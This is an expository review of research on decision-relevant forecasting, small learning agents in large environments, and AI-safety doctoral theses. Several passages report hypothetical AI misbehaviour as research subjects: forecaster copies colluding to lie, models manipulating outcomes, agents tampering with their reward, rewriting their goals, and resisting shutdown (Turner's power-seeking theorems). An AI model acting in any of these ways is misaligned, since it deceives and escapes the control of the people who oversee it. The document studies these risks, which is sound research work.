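An honest forecast can still be useless if it leaves out something important or covers more outcomes than anyone can read. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) want the forecaster to choose which outcomes to distinguish. In their example, a company is deciding whether to install new software, and the results could exceed the target (worth 10), meet it (9), fail slightly (5) or fail badly (0). The company treats outcomes that the forecast groups together as equally likely.

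| Outcomes the forecast distinguishes | Value of the old software | Value of the new software |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 |
| The best two grouped together | 7.90 | 7.38 |
| The best two grouped, and the worst two grouped | 7.40 | 7.75 |

The company can safely group the two good outcomes, but if it also groups the two failures, it makes the wrong choice. Hudson and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can always lead a single forecaster to pick the simplest adequate grouping. A report that puts every outcome in one group is sometimes adequate, so it would need the highest score. But then the forecaster would give that report every time, even when it hid something important.

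Two forecasters can solve this too. The first proposes a grouping and earns more for a simpler one. The second may split the groups further, and if this changes the decision, it gains more than the first could have earned through simplicity. The first forecaster therefore chooses the simplest grouping for which no further split would change the decision. In another version, the first forecaster can reply with still more detail, and the result is the simplest grouping that produces the right decision.

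Hudson and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. One model learned to reveal about 35 pixels per image on average, and a second model still identified more than 98.5% of the digits. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help Claude Sonnet 5 decide which of two programs was better without seeing their code. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under 2, but the tests became less useful. Describing the two-forecaster game in the prompt led to better decisions with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts. The researchers ran only the first turn of the game, so the result shows that the description is a good prompt but doesn't test the game's incentives. They also trained eight open-weight models with actual rewards. Six ended up proposing fewer tests, and accuracy dropped significantly in only one of the eight. The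 UK AI Security Institute funded the work.

### Collusion and pretraining

Under zero-sum scoring, two forecasters can't both raise their scores by colluding, but they may care about something other than their scores. Both could falsely claim that the best action would be a disaster and forecast the second-best accurately. Each would then score zero, the same as if both had been honest. Either could gain by exposing the lie, so the method works only if at least one of them cares enough about its score to do so.

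Using two copies of one model is the easiest way to give both forecasters the same information, but it makes collusion more likely. An EDT agent expects an exact copy to make the same report as it does, so it expects a score of zero whatever it reports and has no reason to be honest. A CDT agent treats the copy's report as fixed and does best by reporting honestly. More capable language models have tended to favour EDT's answers in tests, so designers can't assume that copies will compete. Hudson's training method holds the rival's forecast fixed during each update, which rewards honesty during training, but a model that later reasons about its copy may not behave the same way.

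In pretraining, language models learn to predict existing text and are scored by a strictly proper rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The model's predictions can't change text that already exists, so training doesn't reward manipulation. But a model that learned to search for high-scoring predictions might start to manipulate outcomes once people acted on its predictions. Hudson notes that competition between developers could also favour models whose forecasts make the world more predictable.

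Zero-sum scoring has almost no effect during pretraining, because subtracting a rival's fixed score leaves the updates unchanged. To teach a model not to manipulate decisions, developers would have to train it on cases in which someone acts on its forecasts and the results become known. Human decisions are slow and expensive to collect. Simulated decision makers would be cheaper, but a model might learn to be honest only with them.

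## Reinforcement learning agents smaller than their environments

A scoring rule can reward a forecaster for reporting its true probabilities, but a forecaster much smaller than the world may have no good probabilities to report. Demski and Garrabrant explain why in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*. An agent is part of the world, so to model the world in full detail it would also have to model itself in full detail, and that self-model would be as big as the whole agent. Reinforcement learning theorists have also studied agents too small to model their worlds fully, mostly for engineering reasons.

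### When every hypothesis is false

Realizability is the usual assumption that a Bayesian learner's hypotheses include the truth. When it fails, the learner's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it sees. Suppose a learner is watching a fair coin but has room for only two hypotheses, that heads comes up one third of the time or that it comes up two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the learner is 99.9% sure of the second hypothesis, and whenever tails are ten ahead, it is 99.9% sure of the first. Both happen again and again as the tosses continue.

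MIRI lists other things that can go wrong without realizability, including badly calibrated probabilities and arbitrarily bad estimates of averages. Under the logarithmic score used in pretraining, the learner is still guaranteed never to fall more than a fixed amount behind any of its hypotheses. With two equally likely hypotheses, that amount is one bit. But predicting nearly as well as the better of two false hypotheses may not be very useful.

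Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis is that in many decision problems, the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. In their university lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) link the hypothesis to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. Javed gave a talk on the idea in March 2023. According to a summary by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, he argued that an agent so much smaller than its environment can't represent the best policy even with infinite data, and that algorithms designed for agents with more capacity than they need can fail in a big world. He recommended algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning.

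The two ideas are close, but the big world hypothesis is an empirical claim about many problems, while Demski and Garrabrant's point follows from the agent being part of its world. A program playing a very complicated video game could face a big world and still be as separate from it as Alexei. Javed and Sutton also want algorithms, whereas Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for embedded agents, and *Embedded Agency* makes clear that the theory doesn't have to be something a computer could run.

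### A compact summary of a long history

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, by Shi Dong, Benjamin Van Roy and Zhengyuan Zhou, studies how well an agent can do if it can't store its whole history. The environment's responses may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent keeps a short summary of its current situation, in a form chosen by its designer, and what it has learned about the value of each action.

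Their example is a service station with room for one customer. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs the station 50 cents, while slow service is free but has only a 50% chance of finishing at each step. If any of the last dozen customers waited more than one step, the station gets a bad reputation and the chance of a new arrival falls from 100% to about 10%. Always using fast service earns 50 cents a step, and always using slow service earns about 9 cents.

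The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present. Simple ways of improving on slow service don't work here. An agent that assumes the arrival rate is fixed at 10% calculates that fast service would earn only 5 cents a step. An agent that tries fast service 10% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of serving a dozen customers in a row in one step each, so it sees almost no change in arrivals.

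Dong and colleagues use a version of Q-learning, a value-based method. In this example it needs only four estimates, one for each combination of situation and action. After each action, the agent adjusts the matching estimate towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the new situation. The estimates start high and get a bonus that shrinks with experience, so the agent keeps testing actions it has rarely tried. In simulations, the agent eventually learned that its choices affected arrivals, and it did better than the simpler agents.

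How much an agent can lose by relying on a summary depends on what the summary hides. Let *Q*(*h*, *a*) be the most discounted reward an agent could expect after history *h* if it took action *a* next. The distortion is the largest gap between two histories with the same summary:

$$\Delta = \max_{s,a}\left(\max_{h:\,\phi(h)=s} Q(h,a) \;-\; \min_{h:\,\phi(h)=s} Q(h,a)\right)$$

Here φ(*h*) is the summary of history *h*. Dong and colleagues proved that the agent's long-run average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 4Δ, where Δ is the largest distortion over all sufficiently long planning horizons. Neither this bound nor the time the agent needs depends on how many states the environment has. The time depends on the number of summaries and actions, and on how long it takes to judge the best policy that uses only the summary.

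The bound is useful only if the summary leaves out very little. At the service station, one slow service delays each of the next dozen customers by about nine steps, which costs roughly 12 × 9 × $0.50 = $54. The distortion is at least that large, and a limit of four times $54 is uninformative when the best possible average is 50 cents a step. The agent still does well in this example, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

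Dong and colleagues also tried to show that some loss is unavoidable. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it switches actions from the previous step, and its summary is always the same. Alternating would earn 1 per step, while repeating either action earns nothing, so the loss is 1, which equals the distortion. But their proof considers only those two fixed policies, although their definition also allows random ones. An agent that tossed a coin at each step would earn 1/2 per step on average, so the unavoidable loss here is half of what they state. The absent-minded driver gained from randomizing for the same reason.

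The algorithm in the theorem is also very slow. Its planning horizon grows with the fifth root of time, so it plans 10 steps ahead only after about 100,000 steps, and 100 ahead only after 10 billion. It also discards what it has learned each time the horizon grows, which makes the proof easier. The simulations used a tuned version that doesn't do this. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that bounds of this kind rarely predict actual performance.

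### Tracking instead of settling

A small agent may do better by continually changing its answer, even in a world whose rules never change. Suppose an agent has to predict the next digit of a signal that shows 0 for 100 steps, then 1 for 100 steps, and repeats forever. With eight bits of memory, the agent can keep track of its place in the 200-step cycle and soon stops making mistakes. With one bit, it can store only a guess. It is right half the time if it settles on 0 or 1, but wrong only once every 100 steps if it always replaces its guess with the last digit it saw.

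In reinforcement learning, tracking means continually adjusting to recent experience instead of settling on a fixed solution. Richard Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver studied its role in unchanging environments in 2007. Tracking helps only if the near future resembles the recent past. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, for example, copying the last toss is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while always predicting heads is right 70% of the time.

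*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general objective for such agents, maximizing long-run average reward within a limit on computation. The agent has a fixed computation budget, whereas Halpern and Pass lowered a player's payoff for computing. Researchers had often judged continual learners by how well they remembered old tasks. Under this objective, forgetting something does no harm if it will never be useful again. An agent's regret also need not shrink to zero. The one-bit agent, for example, will always make one more mistake every 100 steps than an agent that can count.

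In 2023, David Abel and colleagues defined continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. Under their definition, whether an agent has stopped learning depends partly on the set of basic behaviours someone chooses to describe it with. The one-bit agent changes its guess forever, but one could also say that it follows a single fixed rule, "repeat the last digit", and has nothing left to learn. If the set contains only "always say 0" and "always say 1", the agent never settles on one of them. If it also contains "repeat the last digit", the agent has settled from the start.

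### Where to spend a few bits

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, worked out exactly what a limited agent should remember in one type of prediction problem. The agent tries to estimate hidden quantities that drift over time, from noisy measurements. Its internal state *S* may hold at most *B* bits of information about the history *H* of what it has observed:

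$$I(S; H) \le B$$

This limits the average amount of information. Limiting the size of the memory itself would be more realistic but much harder to analyse.

Suppose an agent with unlimited memory would make a forecast whose variance is λ. If the agent has only *b* bits for that forecast, the memory limit adds an average squared error of at least λ/4^*b*, so each extra bit cuts this minimum by three quarters. Now suppose the agent has two bits in total for two independent forecasts, with variances of 16 and 1. If it uses one bit on each, the lowest added error is 16/4 + 1/4 = 4.25. It does best by using both bits on the first forecast and ignoring the second, which lowers the added error to 16/16 + 1 = 2. With three bits, it should give two and a half to the first forecast and half a bit to the second.

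An agent normally has to update its memory from the previous, already compressed version, which might lose more information. Wen and colleagues proved that there is no extra loss when the agent tracks a single quantity. But their agent knows exactly how the quantities drift and how noisy the measurements are, and that knowledge doesn't count towards the memory limit. Since the truth is among the agent's hypotheses from the start, the model covers the small memory in Demski and Garrabrant's problem but not the lack of a true hypothesis.

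### An agent simulated by its world

In all of these models, a designer limits the agent's size. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to enforce, and that they rule out making agents more capable by making them larger. They instead put the agent inside the environment, so that an agent of any size is too small.

Their environment must be universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation, and local, meaning that the same rule applies everywhere and each part depends only on its neighbours. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of the eight cells around it. Its colour two steps ahead also depends on the 16 cells around those. Despite its simple rule, the Game of Life can simulate any computer program.

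An agent is then a finite patch of this world. Some cells serve as its input, some as its output, and the rest hold its internal state, which in an ordinary learning system would include the weights of its neural network. The world's rule updates all of them. A patch with 20 internal cells has about a million possible states, so if its input stays the same, it must start repeating itself within about a million steps. The world around it has no such limit. A larger patch can do more, but it is still smaller than the world.

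Lewandowski and colleagues don't suggest building agents in the Game of Life. They use the model to define a goal, called interactivity, for which an agent can always make use of more capacity. It is based on algorithmic complexity, the length *K* of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. An agent's interactivity is the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known:

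$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

Behaviour here includes both inputs and outputs. The table gives rough values for three kinds of behaviour over the next 1,000 steps, with one binary digit per step.

| Behaviour | Complexity of the future | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Very low | Very low | About 0 |
| Copies random coin tosses from outside | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 0 |
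| Repeats an irregular 1,000-digit pattern from its past | About 1,000 bits | Very low | About 1,000 bits |

An agent's interactivity is high only if its behaviour is complex but also predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent's maximum interactivity is at most its capacity plus a constant, and at least a fixed fraction of its capacity minus a constant. Larger agents can therefore reach higher interactivity, but it is bounded for any finite agent.

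They propose that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, and call this a thesis because it is speculative. The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt it. A device that plays the same long, irregular recording in a loop has about as much interactivity as its memory allows, but it doesn't adapt to anything.

### Rewarding an agent for being learnable

No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replaced it with prediction error. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its future behaviour. The agent's score is the difference between the errors of a frozen copy of the predictor and those of a copy that keeps learning.

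In a simplified version, the predictor stores one number, initially 0, as its forecast of the agent's next output. After each output, the learning copy moves its number halfway towards that output. The table shows the total squared errors over three steps.

| Agent's outputs | Frozen copy | Learning copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 3 | 4.81 | −1.81 |

The steady outputs are easy to learn, so the learning copy predicts them better than the frozen copy does. Learning from the alternating outputs makes its predictions worse than the frozen copy's. But if the agent outputs 1 forever, the predictor's number approaches 1, both copies have almost no error, and the score falls to about zero. To keep scoring, the agent has to move on to something the predictor hasn't learned yet but can.

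*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) had called for test environments that capture what a small agent faces in a big world. Lewandowski and colleagues give two conditions for this, that an agent's limited capacity holds it back and that it does worse if it stops learning. They proved that their goal meets both. The proof for the second is short. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the agent's policy stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular enough for a fixed predictor to master. The goal therefore requires endless learning largely because of how they defined it, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as winning games or predicting electricity prices, needs to learn forever.

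Their experiment had no outside world. The agent observed only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and its policy was a neural network of up to four layers that planned ten steps ahead. They compared ordinary networks, which use a nonlinear function called ReLU between layers, with deep linear networks, which leave it out. The ReLU networks' scores collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. The linear networks kept scoring, with actions that rose and fell in slowly changing waves. A fixed linear predictor could follow a short stretch of such a wave, but only one that kept learning could follow all of it. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot.

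Adding layers to a linear network doesn't increase the range of functions it can represent, because a chain of linear steps is still one linear step. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that depth helps because it lets the network change its function faster. The result is therefore better evidence about how fast an agent can adapt than about how much it can represent. The ReLU networks may also have failed partly because they were hard to train. The method traces the effects of each change through ten steps of a four-layer network, which is like training a 40-layer network and can be unstable. The experiment is good evidence that these nonlinear networks do poorly on this task, but it doesn't show that nonlinear agents in general adapt badly.

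### Leaving memory in the world

A small agent can also use its surroundings as memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent observed something else earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page to mark her place in a book. When she later sees the folded page, she knows she must have seen it unfolded before, so she doesn't need to remember having seen it. They prove that a history of observations containing an artifact can always lose at least one observation without becoming less useful for predicting the next one.

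In their experiments, agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal. Each agent saw only the area around it, and the cells differed only in faint patterns of noise. In one version, the shortest path to the goal was visible on the ground. A simple agent with 16 learned weights per action earned more total reward with the path than one with 64 weights per action earned without it. The agents received no instruction to use the path and no special reward for doing so.

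The researchers had drawn the visible path straight to the goal, so it showed the agent where to go as well as where it had been. Other experiments varied the kind of path, and only some kinds reduced the memory an agent needed. In the experiment closest to a trail of breadcrumbs, the path formed as the agent moved, and Martin and colleagues report that the agents benefited there too.

The definition is strict because an artifact has to make the earlier observation certain. If someone else might fold the corner of Alice's page, the fold no longer guarantees that observation, and she can't rely on it as memory outside herself.

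### What the models leave out

The question in these papers came mainly from reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues cite Hutter's work on AIXI but no agent foundations research, and the US Army Research Office funded their work. Wen and colleagues trace the study of limited agents to Simon and to Russell and Subramanian. Martin and colleagues start from the argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a person's memory can extend into the environment.

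Lewandowski and colleagues cite *Embedded Agency* for the point that researchers usually leave an agent's embedded nature out of their formulations. They also cite a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that put AIXI inside its environment. But they took their main question from Javed and Sutton, took their test conditions from Kumar's group, and had Canadian research funding. Their paper is probably best seen as parallel work that borrowed a framing from MIRI.

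It also removes part of what made Emmy's situation difficult. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that if everything that affects the agent's internal state arrives through its input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that sees only part of its environment. This restores the kind of clean boundary that separates Alexei from his game. Even a collision that scrambles the agent's internal cells would count as another input.

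The hardest parts of Demski and Garrabrant's problem involve self-reference. MIRI gives the example of mapping a road still under construction, whose builders will look at the map and do whatever it doesn't show, so no map can be accurate, however much paper is available. Nothing like this happens in the reinforcement learning models. In Wen and colleagues' model, the hidden quantities drift in the same way whatever the agent predicts. Dong and colleagues' environment can respond to the agent's past actions, so it could include a predictor that guesses from the agent's record, but not one that reads the agent's code. Lewandowski and colleagues' agent learns to predict its own behaviour from experience and doesn't reason about its own program.

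MIRI researchers had made progress on self-reference, which the university theorists' small agents lack, by giving up the limit on agent size. They describe reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. Agents with access to such an oracle can reason about each other without getting stuck in an infinite loop, but they need unlimited computing power.

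Lewandowski and colleagues also leave out self-modification. An agent in a universal environment could in principle rewrite its own learning rule, but they treat the rule as fixed. They don't ask how an agent could tell whether a change to itself would preserve its goals, which Demski and Garrabrant consider a central part of the problem. The summary in Dong and colleagues' model is also fixed. Its designer has already decided which features of the world matter, so the agent never has to choose its own concepts or replace them when they turn out to be wrong.

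### Whether a larger agent would be enough

Many AI developers would say that an agent too small for its environment should be made bigger. On this view, tracking is only a way of coping with a small memory. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, argues that neural networks given more data and computing power generalize better and come closer to ideal Bayesian reasoning. It also points out that GPT-3's size had not brought the diminishing returns that many expected. Since then, developers of language models have mostly trained very large networks and fixed their weights before releasing them, with great success.

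On the 200-step signal, tracking helps an agent with one bit of memory, but an agent with eight bits can learn the cycle and then stop learning. For any finite pattern, a large enough agent can settle on a fixed answer and perform perfectly. The big world hypothesis is that for many important problems, agents can't come close to the size required. The success of models with fixed weights shows that an agent can do a great deal without representing everything. Such models can still adapt, since a language model changes its answers in response to what it reads in a conversation. Whether that counts as learning depends on how we describe the agent, as it did for the one-bit agent.

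Making agents larger doesn't let them model their environment completely if it contains other agents of the same kind. If two equally large agents each try to hold a complete model of the other, each model has to include the other agent's model of the first, and neither agent has enough room. Enlarging both agents also enlarges each one's environment. Such agents need a way to reason well with incomplete models, which the reinforcement learning papers have so far studied mainly in environments that don't reason about the agent.

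## Doctoral theses that brought safety questions into computer science departments

Several safety questions entered universities through doctoral students who were already worried about advanced AI. Their supervisors supplied mathematical methods and a place in an established field. Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) produced three theses in this way. It helped that the group already studied how ideal, extremely capable agents behave.

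### What it means to call AIXI optimal

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a universal theory of artificial intelligence based on algorithmic probability*, introduced AIXI by joining two older theories. Decision theory tells an agent how to act if it knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction tells it how to predict data from an unknown source. AIXI considers every environment ν that a program could simulate, and gives it a weight that depends on *K*(ν), the length in bits of the shortest such program. It then follows the policy π with the highest value of

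$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu(\pi),$$

where *V*_ν(π) is the discounted reward the policy would collect on average in ν. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program, and AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares it to a chess computer that plays perfectly by working through every possible line of moves.

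Hutter argued that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) undermined the known arguments for this. One of them was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proved that every policy, including one that always takes the same action, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

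The proof is short for policies that don't randomize. Suppose policy B does at least as well as policy A everywhere and better somewhere. Then there is a history that both could reach and after which they first choose differently. We can then construct an environment that plays back the observations from that history whatever the agent does. If the agent then makes A's choice, it gets the maximum reward forever, and otherwise it gets nothing. A program can simulate this environment, because it is a finite list of observations followed by a simple rule. A and B earn the same until the history ends, but after that only A earns any reward, which contradicts the assumption that B does at least as well everywhere.

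Leike also showed that a bad choice of starting weights can permanently stop a Bayesian agent from exploring. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, and sitting still earns 0.05. The agent gives 99% of its weight to worlds in which doing anything else ends all reward forever. Its expected reward for trying anything else is then at most 0.01 per step, so it sits still. Sitting still gives it no evidence about its other options, so it never tries them, even if one would earn 1. Leike called such weights a dogmatic prior, and concluded that AIXI is only a relative standard of intelligence because its behaviour depends heavily on the weights.

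### Exploration and fatal mistakes

An agent can escape the dogmatic prior with Thompson sampling. It picks one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. In the example, each pick has a 1% chance of selecting an environment where other actions are safe, so the agent has a 63% chance of trying another action within 100 picks. Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, which means the agent's expected reward approaches the best it could still get from its current position.

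An agent that has destroyed itself easily meets that standard, since no policy could do better from there. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a chapter, based on a paper with Michael Cohen and others, showing that asymptotically optimal agents will eventually be incapacitated. The argument resembles Leike's proof. For any act the agent has never tried, some computable world matches everything it has seen so far and gives the maximum reward forever after that act. An agent that has to do well in every computable world must therefore try the act at some point, unless it is already receiving close to the maximum reward. The agent can't distinguish the real world from that one until it tries the act, so it also tries the act in the real world, where some acts are fatal.

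The chapter's alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a human mentor act. It learns to outperform the mentor and asks for help less and less. In small grid worlds with traps, it did better than asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into them.

At Oxford, Cohen further developed the idea of learning from a mentor. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen*, this work is motivated by the worry that an advanced agent would tamper with whatever system scores its performance, and that this would probably kill everyone. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) describes an agent that judges a plan by the worst of its plausible models of the world.

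Suppose a familiar method is worth 0.6. One model, with 95% of the weight, predicts that a new method will be worth 0.9, and another, with 5%, predicts that it will end all reward. An ordinary Bayesian agent values the new method at 0.855 and uses it. A pessimistic agent that considers enough models to cover 99% of the weight values the new method at its worst case, 0, and keeps the familiar one. If it considered only enough models to cover 90%, it would leave out the second model and use the new method.

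Cohen proved that, for any new event the mentor would never cause, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid causing it. This safety guarantee doesn't require anyone to list the dangers in advance. But a more pessimistic agent also rejects more good ideas that the mentor has never tried, and the agent in the theorem is idealized. The thesis also proves a similar result for an agent that imitates a person. If an event is unlikely when the person acts, it stays unlikely, within a limit, when the imitator acts.

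### Agents that meet each other or change themselves

Because AIXI is uncomputable, it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. Game theorists call a similar difficulty the grain of truth problem. Players who learn by Bayes' rule need to give some weight to what the others will actually do, but what each player does depends on its beliefs about the others. Leike solved this with MIRI's reflective oracles, which the previous section described. They can be used to build a large class of policies that includes the best Bayesian responses to other members of the class. Players who use Thompson sampling over this class get as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable environment. A program can approximate the construction, but far too slowly for practical use.

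*Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (Everitt, 2019) is a thesis entirely about safety. Everitt and Hutter had argued, in a book chapter in *Universal artificial intelligence*, that the theory of AIXI makes it possible to prove things about an AI system's motivations. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile of Everitt lists papers on decision theory, on agents that seize control of their own reward, and on agents that can rewrite their own goals.

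Everitt and coauthors found that the ability to rewrite its own goals is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its current goals. Suppose that, by an agent's current goals, a running factory is worth 0.6 and an idle one is worth 0, but the agent could rewrite those goals so that every outcome is worth 1. After the rewrite, it would have no reason to keep the factory running. If it foresees this and judges the result by its current goals, it leaves them unchanged, because an idle factory is worth less than a running one. If it instead used the goals it would have after the rewrite, it would value the change at 1 and make it.

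### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Alex Turner brought a safety question to a department at Oregon State University that had no theory like Hutter's. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), refers sceptical readers to books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. Bostrom and others had argued informally that an agent with almost any goal would want power and resources. Turner made this argument into a theorem about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

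Turner proved that in a range of situations where an agent can be switched off, most reward functions have an optimal policy under which the agent stays on and keeps its options open. In a simple case, the agent can let itself be switched off, or stay on and then settle in one of three other states. Suppose it cares only about where it ends up, and the four final states have four different rewards. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24 ways to assign them. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on.

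The theorem counts possible goals but doesn't measure how likely each one is. Designers don't pick rewards at random, and a trained system may not maximize its reward. Another chapter addresses part of this by extending the result to many decision procedures that aren't optimal but that someone could redirect from one goal to another. Turner concludes that advanced agents would very probably resist correction. Because the extended result still doesn't show which goals training produces, the theorem supports that conclusion only if the agents' goals resemble a typical draw from the set it counts.

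The thesis also offers a partial remedy, called attainable utility preservation. The agent loses reward for changing how well it could pursue a list of other goals. Suppose a factory robot would gain 1 by taking a shortcut that spills paint, but the spill would reduce its ability to pursue each of ten other goals by 0.3. The total penalty of 3 exceeds the gain, so the robot takes the longer route. The method worked in experiments even when Turner and coauthors chose the other goals at random.

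### What the supervisors added

The supervisor's field shaped each question. Hutter's students proved theorems about all computable environments, and Leike thanks Hutter for "forcing me to be absolutely rigorous in my mathematical arguments". Turner's adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, worked on reinforcement learning. Turner thanks Tadepalli for trusting a student to choose directions before they made obvious sense, so Tadepalli seems to have given Turner freedom more than a topic. Cohen's thesis ends with a faster way of fitting Gaussian processes, a statistical method for measuring uncertainty and a speciality of Cohen's supervisor, Michael Osborne. When the amount of data grows tenfold, Cohen's method takes a little over ten times as long, while older exact methods take about a thousand times as long.

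Caspar Oesterheld came from the Center on Long-Term Risk with questions about copies, predictors and threats. Oesterheld began a doctorate with Conitzer at Duke University and finished it at Carnegie Mellon after Conitzer moved there. Conitzer's dissertation was about computing with people's preferences, and much of the later work concerned voting and auctions. Oesterheld's doctoral work turned these questions about copies, predictors and threats into theorems about equilibria and how hard they are to compute. Their paper on taking money from causal decision theorists made Oxford University Press's "Best of Philosophy" list for 2021, according to Conitzer's CV.

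Funding often came from both AI safety organizations and conventional academic sources. According to the acknowledgments in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which became a chapter of Turner's thesis, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Center for Human-Compatible AI supported Turner, while the National Science Foundation supported Tadepalli. Leike had university scholarships, and MIRI paid for workshops and some travel. An Australian Research Council grant supported Catt's work. Leike's main questions came from Hutter's theory, so that thesis is only partly about a problem adopted from AI safety, while Turner's and Cohen's clearly are.

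David Hyland's thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is an example of what a department produces on nearby questions without this kind of start. Hyland asks how self-interest can be used to bring about good outcomes. The supervisors, Michael Wooldridge and Julian Gutierrez, work on formal verification, which uses logic to check whether a system must behave as required. The first half of the thesis applies those methods to contracts, taxes and payments between agents. The second half models agents that weigh what they would gain against the mental effort of departing from their prior beliefs and habits, much as Halpern and Pass count the computation an agent uses against its payoff. At the University of Chicago, Wu (2025) studied "strategic alignment" in AI, a term borrowed from business management, with examples such as filter bubbles and the treatment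 of gig workers.

Hyland started with a set of methods and explored what they could achieve, whereas Turner and Cohen started with a particular disaster, such as an agent that resists being switched off or seizes its own reward, and looked for conditions under which it would or wouldn't happen. The two communities still overlap. Hyland thanks Lewis Hammond, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jan Kulveit, who all contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report that Conitzer and Oesterheld also co-wrote.

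### Where the graduates went

Most of the students published their safety-motivated work in leading venues for AI, machine learning or learning theory, where it went through ordinary peer review.

| Author and university | Supervisor's field | Where the work appeared | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, ANU | Universal AI | COLT, UAI | DeepMind, then OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Everitt, ANU | Universal AI | IJCAI, AGI | DeepMind |
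| Catt, ANU | Universal AI | IJCAI, CPP | DeepMind |
| Turner, Oregon State | Reinforcement learning | NeurIPS, AIES | Google DeepMind |
| Cohen, Oxford | Probabilistic machine learning | COLT, NeurIPS, *Journal of Machine Learning Research* | University of California, Berkeley |
| Oesterheld, Carnegie Mellon | Computational game theory | AAAI, AAMAS, *Philosophical Quarterly* | Redwood Research |

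Some doctoral students left for industry before finishing their theses. *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists DeepMind as Everitt's first affiliation, a year before his thesis. Hutter is now a senior researcher at DeepMind and a professor at ANU, according to his home page, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*.

Most of those who moved kept working on safety but changed topics. Leike went on to lead teams working on the alignment of language models, and Turner studied how to steer such models by altering their internal activity. Oesterheld, whom Filan introduced as a doctoral student in February 2026, has since finished, and MATS describes the new job as improving how models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, often in collaboration with Anthropic. Cohen's topic changed least, and LawZero's *Michael Cohen* describes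 continuing work on agents that stay safe however capable they are. Cohen also co-wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025).

In their ANU theses, Leike and Catt disagree about whether the theory of universal AI leads to working systems. Leike called AIXI a description of strong AI, not a recipe for building it, and noted that neural networks easily outperformed the existing approximations. Catt later defended universal AI as a realistic approach to general intelligence, arguing that better and better approximations of AIXI will eventually become practical. The graduates' later careers fit Leike's view better, since the labs that hired them build neural networks.

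Whether a department kept working on the topic seems to have depended on the supervisor. Hutter's group produced theses on it over at least six years. *Emanuel Tewolde* describes Tewolde's doctoral work under Conitzer in the same Carnegie Mellon lab, and interests in game theory and learning. At Oregon State, Turner brought the question and much of the funding, which gave the department less reason to continue.

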